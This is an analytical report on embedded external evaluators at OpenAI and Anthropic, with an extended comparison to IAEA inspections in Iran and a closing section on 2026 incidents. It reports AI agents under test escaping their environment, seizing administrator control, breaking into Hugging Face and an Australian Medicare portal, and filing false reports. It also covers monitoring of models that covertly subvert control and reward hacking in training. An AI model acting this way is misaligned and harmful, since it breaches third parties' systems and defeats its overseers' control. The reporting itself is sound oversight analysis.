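The report also drew on a three-week test in March 2026, in which a METR staff member examined part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

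The same two organizations, METR and Redwood, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who saw internal code and documentation, spoke to some technical staff and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood accepted this arrangement for a pilot and said they expected more openness in future.

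### Two sets of standards

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Jacob Steinhardt, the head of the evaluator Transluce. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings. They keep full editorial control.
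2. A developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, as well as the terms of their access. They can speak to the board without a filter. The developer may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
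5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The second set comes from GovAI, a research organization, where Charnock and colleagues considered seven questions about how to set up an embedded assessment: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish and to whom they take serious concerns. They want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also want developers to give evaluators a specific reason for refusing any request for information.

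The two documents agree on most points. GovAI gives more weight to the developer's worries that a visitor may pick up trade secrets by accident and that staff will lose working time. Its possible remedies include supervising evaluators and making them wait before they work for a rival. Supervision is hard to reconcile with the private conversations that the Forum wants, because an engineer is unlikely to be frank about a colleague's mistake while someone is monitoring the conversation.

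GovAI also points to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. These precedents support the claim that inspectors can work inside a business without ruining it. But the paper cites American statutes and regulations for all three, and an AI evaluator has no comparable law to rely on when a developer refuses access.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the Forum published its letter. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic intends the evaluators to test models and their safeguards, assess alignment, observe models during training and speak directly to employees, with access "comparable to an employee's". This planned access is close to the Forum's fifth condition, but Anthropic acknowledged that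 no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details remained open.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. This investment is not Accenture's fee. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, but says long-term funding should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

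Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large organizations, with training planned for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore does not meet the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the developer. A fixed fee would satisfy the separate rule against payment that depends on findings, but a firm that hopes to renew its evaluation contract and sell Claude under another would still have good reason to soften its criticism.

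One argument for Accenture is that it has far more staff than any non-profit evaluator, and continuous assessment at several developers will need many people. Another is that the deal is non-exclusive, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can take on other evaluators. A second evaluator with no stake in Claude could check some of what Accenture reports.

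METR was the most likely candidate. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it was in talks with METR about embedded work that METR would pay for itself. That arrangement would avoid the conflict over fees, but The Straits Times reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. The field is so small that an evaluator with the right skills and no connection to any developer may be very hard to find, which is one reason the Forum asks for several evaluators at once.

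### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

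The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He suspected that the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who worked closely with such groups could be fired next.

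OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not explained the breach in public, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

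Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. Contact with outsiders seems to have played a part in both accounts, and the dispute is over whether that contact broke the rules and whether it was the true reason for the firings. People outside the company cannot settle this without the evidence that OpenAI is withholding.

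The effect on evaluators does not depend much on who is right. Employees who talk to an embedded assessor now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside safety groups, and some will say less. The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation in its fourth condition, but none of its five conditions protects the staff who speak to them.

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was one of the four organizations it chose in November.

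### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the four organizations receive access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the company's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

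| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved training versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; also the monitoring of models, under a preliminary agreement | Saved versions from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, misalignment monitoring records |
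| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, and how to improve them | OpenAI's alignment evaluations of models after their main training |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring, debugging and alignment | The internal workings of models, which it analyses on its own platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Within the run it examines, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it goes. This freedom is valuable because an evaluator who has to agree on every test in advance can find only the kinds of failure somebody already suspected.

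Of the four, Goodfire fits the Forum's first condition least well. Its researchers study model internals, which is the deepest kind of technical access. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a firm may find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

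OpenAI has four organizations working on different problems, so it meets the Forum's call for several evaluators, at least in number. Together they cover alignment and monitoring, two of the three areas that GovAI considers the minimum. None of the four announced projects centres on the third area, the security controls and permissions that limit what internal agents can do. That choice is surprising, given that agents got out of their test environment over the summer.

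### What Apollo can see and say

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

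Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten the company's intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. The rule is good, but Apollo will have trouble enforcing it, because evaluators can seldom tell why a company withheld a document they have not seen.

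Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on the remaining questions. Each will describe the methods, the conclusions and anything Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but again not just because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. In the summer, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions, so this is clear progress within a few months.

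A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof in the training data and reward records and publish what it finds, subject to redaction. If it finds no proof, it can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

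The rule is reasonable because engineers misremember things, and a company should not have to answer in public for a remark made over lunch. The right to mention a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to attest, because readers will wonder what it would not confirm. This would put real pressure on the company if Apollo could write that "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about rewards in one training run," but very little if Apollo could only mention declined attestations in general terms. OpenAI could then point out that it also declines to confirm things that are false.

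Set against GovAI's seven questions, Apollo's pilot is narrower than Anthropic's plan for Accenture but much more definite.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Apollo at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Agent monitoring, agent security controls and alignment | Attempts at subversion, and whether they are detectable | Models, their alignment and their safeguards |
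| How to gather information | The same access as staff who do comparable work | Agreed materials, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Access "comparable to an employee's" |
| How long | Continuously | Four months | Investment planned over five years |
| When | At all times, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Two stages, within agreed periods | From training onwards |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed beforehand | Set grounds for withholding material | Paid directly by Anthropic; many details open in September |
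| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports, with their limits explained | No reporting standard in September |
| Serious concerns | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body | The board committee promised in the Accord | The board committee promised in the Accord |

Two reports in four months would match GovAI's quarterly pace if both appear on time. Both companies are weakest on the last row, which depends on a committee they only "aim" to convene by the end of January.

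### Whether the pilot meets Altman's pledge

Critics of the pilot object mainly to its limits on talking to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees tell evaluators what they have overlooked. The arrangement discourages employees who are not on the list from volunteering that information.

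OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can request company statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The table of projects supports her claim with respect to technical material.

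But Altman promised "employee-like access", and an employee does not need permission to speak to most colleagues, so the pilot falls short of the plain meaning of his words. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, held that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November, Apollo accepted less and called the result a first step. This was probably a sensible compromise, since Apollo had no power to compel anything and walking away would have left it with less access and no report.

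Mowshowitz also welcomes the pilot but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord and does not mention what Altman said on 12 September. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it requires an independent assessor but no particular access, and OpenAI has already done more than that. To fulfil Altman's pledge, OpenAI would still have to give evaluators access to its internal messages and let them talk freely with its staff, and it alone decides whether a second phase will include these.

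## Iran: nuclear inspections under a protocol it never ratified

OpenAI can decide on its own how much its outside evaluators see next year. Iran has had a similar choice over part of its nuclear programme since 2003. It twice let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for governments, use powers from a protocol that Iran had signed but never ratified, and both times it later withdrew those powers.

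### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections under a "comprehensive safeguards agreement". Inspectors check that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Iran's agreement has been in force since 1974. Such an agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, but *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that in practice inspectors can monitor only the facilities and activities that the government has declared.

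The weakness of inspecting only declared facilities became clear after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual visits had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign on top of their ordinary inspection agreement.

A state under the protocol must also declare research on nuclear fuel that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, certain imports and exports, the use of each building near a declared facility, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit more places, a power known as complementary access. They must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a location the state has not declared, and at least two hours' notice before certain inspections of declared facilities. They can swipe surfaces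 and have laboratories test the samples for traces of nuclear material.

Without these powers, under ordinary safeguards, the agency can account for the material a state has declared. But it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has nothing undeclared unless Iran implements the protocol, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its 35-nation Board of Governors. Similarly, AI evaluators with shallow access who find nothing dangerous cannot give credible assurance that there is nothing dangerous to find.

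By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol with the IAEA in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Iran signed its additional protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

Article 17 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998) lets a state apply the protocol provisionally before ratifying it. The state may declare that it will do so at any date before the protocol enters into force, and the IAEA's director general then informs all member states. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows treaties to offer this option. Article 17 sets no minimum period for provisional application and requires no notice before a state stops.

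### 2003 to 2006: acting "as if"

Iran signed the protocol on 18 December 2003, after the IAEA had spent most of the year investigating nuclear work that Iran had concealed. The IAEA (2003) announced that day that Iran had promised to comply with the protocol even before it entered into force.

It is unclear whether this promise legally bound Iran. Normally, only provisional application of the protocol would have done so. The IAEA (2025) later wrote that Iran had implemented the protocol "voluntarily" in these years, and mentioned Article 17 only for the second period, from 2016. The agency's 2026 report, however, describes the first period as provisional too. The agency's language at the time favours reading Iran's implementation as voluntary. In a brief that the United Nations (2006) circulated, it wrote that Iran was continuing to act "as if" the protocol were in force, by making timely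 declarations and giving access to locations.

Inspectors learned a good deal under the protocol. By early 2006, the IAEA had confirmed parts of Iran's account of its work on uranium conversion, laser enrichment, fuel fabrication and a heavy-water reactor, according to an agency report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The agency had used the ordinary agreement and the protocol together, so it is hard to tell how much the protocol alone contributed.

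Iran also let inspectors into certain military sites, which went beyond the protocol, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The agency still wanted access to purchasing records, equipment with both civilian and military uses, and the people involved. Nuclear inspectors, like AI evaluators, had to negotiate separately for some of the interviews they most needed.

The first period ended in a dispute over Iran's earlier concealment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005. In February 2006 it called on Iran to ratify the protocol promptly and to keep acting on it in the meantime (IAEA, 2006). The director general reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 4 February, and Iran stopped applying the protocol two days later.

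### The deals of 2013 and 2015

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium, the process that makes fuel for reactors and, taken further, material for bombs. It also gave inspectors daily access to its two main enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow. In return it received limited relief from sanctions. The deal was political and did not include the Additional Protocol. It served its purpose as an interim arrangement, because the parties extended it beyond the planned six months until a fuller agreement replaced it.

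The fuller agreement was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015. It was also a political commitment, although the Security Council endorsed it in resolution 2231, which was set to expire after ten years. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek ratification from its parliament in 2023, eight years after the deal's adoption. In a report by the Iranian news agency ISNA, *Iran* (2015), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called provisional application a "confidence-building measure".

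Iran began provisionally applying the protocol on 16 January 2016, this time expressly under Article 17. A non-binding deal had therefore led to a step that is normally legally binding. Both sides often wrote as though this step were not binding. Iranian statements described the protocol as voluntary, and the IAEA (2022) used the same word for the JCPOA's measures in general.

### What inspectors did with the second period

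In 2019 the IAEA made 33 complementary access visits in Iran, or about one every 11 days. Tirone (2020), in *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year*, also reports more than 400 inspections and 1,103 person-days on the ground that year, an average of about three inspectors in the country each day. Another 269 people monitored or analysed Iran for the agency. According to the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, instruments at the enrichment plants measured enrichment levels in real time. Provisional application of the protocol cost about €3.0 million a year (IAEA, 2020), which is small by the standards of both nuclear diplomacy and AI.

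In March 2020 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board that he had questions about possible undeclared nuclear material at three locations. Israel National News reported his complaint that Iran had not let inspectors into the two they had asked to visit. Grossi went to Tehran in August and reached an agreement. Inspectors then visited one of the two locations and took samples, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is 'fair and firm' with Iran, says Grossi*, and by November they had visited the other.

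Inspectors who were supposed to get access on 24 hours' notice had waited at least five months, and Iran could have used the time to clean up. The visits still mattered, because the agency went on to press Iran about uranium at three undeclared locations, including those two. By May 2022 Iran had not offered a technically credible explanation, according to the Arms Control Association. Years after Iran stopped applying the protocol, the issue was central to the Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025 and its referral of Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

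### What Iran stopped in February 2021

The second period ended because of sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and promised the highest level of economic sanctions. Iran announced a partial withdrawal a year later, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster KVIA, but it kept applying the protocol. The record pace of inspections in 2019 came after the United States had left the deal.

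Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, after its parliament had passed a law requiring the government to do so. Iran News' *Cessation of Additional Protocol Had a Strategic Message* quotes the deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who expected no American action on sanctions by that date and said that Iran would suspend the protocol.

That day Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule under its ordinary safeguards agreement that requires it to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA insists that Code 3.1 is legally binding and that Iran is breaching it. It does not accuse Iran of breaching the protocol, but cites Security Council and Board resolutions calling on Iran to implement and ratify it.

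However, the result for inspectors was much the same, since they received neither the updated declarations nor the early designs. The agency had a better legal complaint where the obligation was binding, but it still got no information about Iran's planned reactors.

### Cameras the agency could not watch

Iran had also decided to end the extra monitoring it had accepted under the JCPOA, such as cameras in centrifuge workshops. These measures were separate from the protocol. Grossi negotiated a stopgap for them in Tehran two days before the deadline. The agency's JCPOA equipment would keep running and inspectors could service it, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use them to recover what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record it needs to account for material and equipment between visits.

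The stopgap was a clever way to postpone the argument, because Iran could withhold information from the agency without destroying it, and a later settlement could give the agency access to it. Until then, the agency could not check what the cameras had recorded, and the arrangement depended on short extensions. In May 2021 Iran renewed it for a single month, according to IRNA's *Iran extends agreement with IAEA for one more month* (2021).

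The archive soon had a gap. In June 2021 an apparent attack hit a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and that camera's footage went missing, according to the Lebanese outlet Sawt Beirut International. Iran removed the other three and did not allow replacements until December. In a report published by Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, the IAEA acknowledges that the workshop could have made parts before the new cameras arrived.

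On 8 June 2022 the Board censured Iran over the unexplained uranium. The same day, Iran asked the agency to remove its JCPOA equipment. By 11 June inspectors had removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant (IAEA, 2022). About 40 cameras remained (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*), so Iran had cut the total by about two-fifths.

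That left sealed, incomplete recordings for February 2021 to June 2022, and none for a later period. In remarks quoted by The Jewish Press (2022), Grossi said in September 2022 that a return to the deal would require the agency to establish whether the sealed data were complete and accurate. Even then, he expected "considerable challenges" in confirming that Iran's declared stock of centrifuges and heavy water matched what the agency had known before February 2021.

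By March 2023 Grossi was speaking of a "new baseline", according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization. With a baseline, inspectors can count the centrifuges they are shown and track them from then on, but they cannot learn from it how many Iran built while they were away or whether some are elsewhere.

### The war and the uranium record

The agency's best-known statement that it had lost continuity of knowledge is about a later, more serious gap. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

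Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement, which he called "the sole legally binding treaty" on the matter (UN News, 2025). In September he and Araghchi, by then foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to undamaged facilities (TRT World, *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*).

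The Cairo agreement lasted just over ten weeks. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the agreement that day. The agency had already told its members it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared uranium at the facilities affected by the war, according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

The missing material included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need. If enriched further, it would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure. Ordinary safeguards covered this uranium, so its disappearance from the record was a failure of binding inspections in wartime. The earlier gap, in records of centrifuges and their parts, arose instead because Iran had ended the monitoring it had accepted under the JCPOA, a political commitment.

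American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September, and had seen none of the bombed sites.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that little was likely to follow, since Russia and China can veto any action. The referral came 15 months after the finding, and the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) describes repeated deferrals meant to give Iran time to change course.

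Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had already ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

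### Whether the interim access was worth having

The case for this arrangement rests mainly on access to the undeclared locations. Satellites and intelligence services can identify a suspicious building, but inspectors have to go inside to take samples. Without the protocol, the agency's formal alternative was a special inspection under the ordinary agreement, which could require the Board's approval and would have been a much more public confrontation. North Korea refused one in 1993. The protocol let Iran admit inspectors as a matter of routine, or at least present their visits as routine.

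The case against the arrangement is that Iran used access as a bargaining chip, and the agency could not grant most of what Iran wanted in return, such as relief from American sanctions. Inspectors did have some influence over the Board's votes, because their reports supplied the evidence. But Iran reduced access within days of an adverse step in 2006 and 2022, and on the same day as one in 2025, so inspectors had a reason to soften reports that might end the inspections. The agency kept publishing damaging findings anyway, and lost access as a result.

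Iran's treatment of Code 3.1 suggests that it might have dropped the protocol even if it had ratified it. But inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared facilities under the 1974 agreement for more than four years after the protocol lapsed, through the censure of 2022 and the removal of the cameras, until the attacks of June 2025. This may be partly because ordinary inspections required less of Iran. Iran could also leave the protocol with few legal consequences, whereas abandoning ordinary safeguards would have put its membership of the NPT in question. Both reasons probably played a part, and the second is a good argument for ratification.

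The interim access was still worth having, since Iran was unlikely to ratify in 2016 and the realistic alternative was to do without those visits. Any supporters who expected the record to survive a withdrawal had a weaker case. Even if Iran signed an agreement to restore access, the agency could not recover the years of monitoring it had missed at the workshops.

### How far this applies to AI

Like the IAEA's inspectors, AI evaluators can lose access because of disputes they have no part in. The American export directive of June 2026 could have shut British testers out of Anthropic's models because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Evaluators also depend on the companies they criticize for their next round of access. The IAEA is at least funded by its member states, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

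AI contracts could adapt the sealed-camera arrangement by requiring a developer that suspends an evaluation to preserve its logs and model versions for later inspection. The Iranian recordings stayed in Iran, and their release depended on reviving the nuclear deal, which never happened. This is a reason to keep a copy outside the developer's control and set a date when the evaluator may open it.

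Uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can find years later, and inspectors can weigh a stockpile. By contrast, someone can copy a model's weights without leaving a physical trace, and a developer can delete a log in seconds. But evaluators can test a saved model again long afterwards, whereas inspectors can't go back and see what happened in an Iranian centrifuge workshop in 2021. A gap in AI access is therefore easier to repair than the inspection gap in Iran if the developer has kept everything, and possibly harder if it hasn't.

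Iran is also a sovereign state, and other governments could do little to compel it short of sanctions or force. An AI developer is subject to the law of the country where it operates, so a legislature can require it to admit evaluators and fine it if it refuses. Governments therefore have less excuse for leaving access to AI companies on interim terms for as long as Iran's protocol has gone unratified.

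The biggest difference from AI evaluation is that inspectors in Iran had an older, binding agreement to fall back on, which an AI evaluator whose contract ends usually lacks. When Iran dropped the protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring, inspectors lost access to undeclared sites and the workshops but kept their right to enter the enrichment plants. That right let the agency verify 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium before the bombing.

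## The AI incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents under test got into other organizations' computer systems. The owners learned of it when the developer noticed and told them, unless they detected the intrusion themselves. Nobody had the kind of warning the IAEA had when Iran cut back inspections and the agency knew immediately what it could no longer see.

A promise to report incidents mainly shortens the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. But in the best-documented case of the year, nearly all of the delay came before the developer recognized the incident.

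### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which AI model was behind it.

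OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's August technical report describes what followed. On 19 July an alert pointed to odd behaviour by agents in a hacking test. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had come across the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

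Hugging Face waited nine days from the start of the break-in to hear from OpenAI, the company responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the wait at roughly ten days. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. Earlier notice would have spared Hugging Face a good deal of work. It first used commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but they refused the material because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model it could run itself.

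OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch the problem. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, and on 6 July it reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

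OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that agents were communicating with one another. It acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The speed of the report to JFrog seems to reflect software companies' long-standing practice of reporting a flaw to the product's maker. A company whose own agents keep escaping has no equally obvious party to notify.

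Governments had even less direct access to the information. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no government agency. The victim reported the attack to the police but could not yet say who was responsible.

### Australia, Anthropic, Meta and Google

In Australia, the victim was the government. OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

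Without a date of discovery, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 84 days it spent unaware and how many it spent deciding what to do. The company said in October that it had continued a broader review of model activity and had notified affected organizations. If that review uncovered the Australian case, OpenAI was probably unaware of it for most of the delay, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have done little to shorten the delay.

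Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during faulty tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of the earliest at least 91 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both announced in the weeks after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

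A second group of Anthropic incidents did less damage but took longer to find. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites a US State Department official as saying that a test model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise its systems. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report, says Anthropic detected these incidents in late September, so it took nearly four months or more to discover the May application. The State Department had received all 20 forms, but an odd application does not by itself show that an AI agent filled it in.

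It is less clear whether Google had an incident. OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, which would include Google, but it gives no incident, date or victim. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) names only Anthropic and Meta as other companies whose systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Notice to public | Delay |
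|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July; related alert on 27 June | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July from the victim; 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days to the victim, 10 to OpenAI's announcement |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | No date given | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is a government) | No date given | 84 days to the victim |
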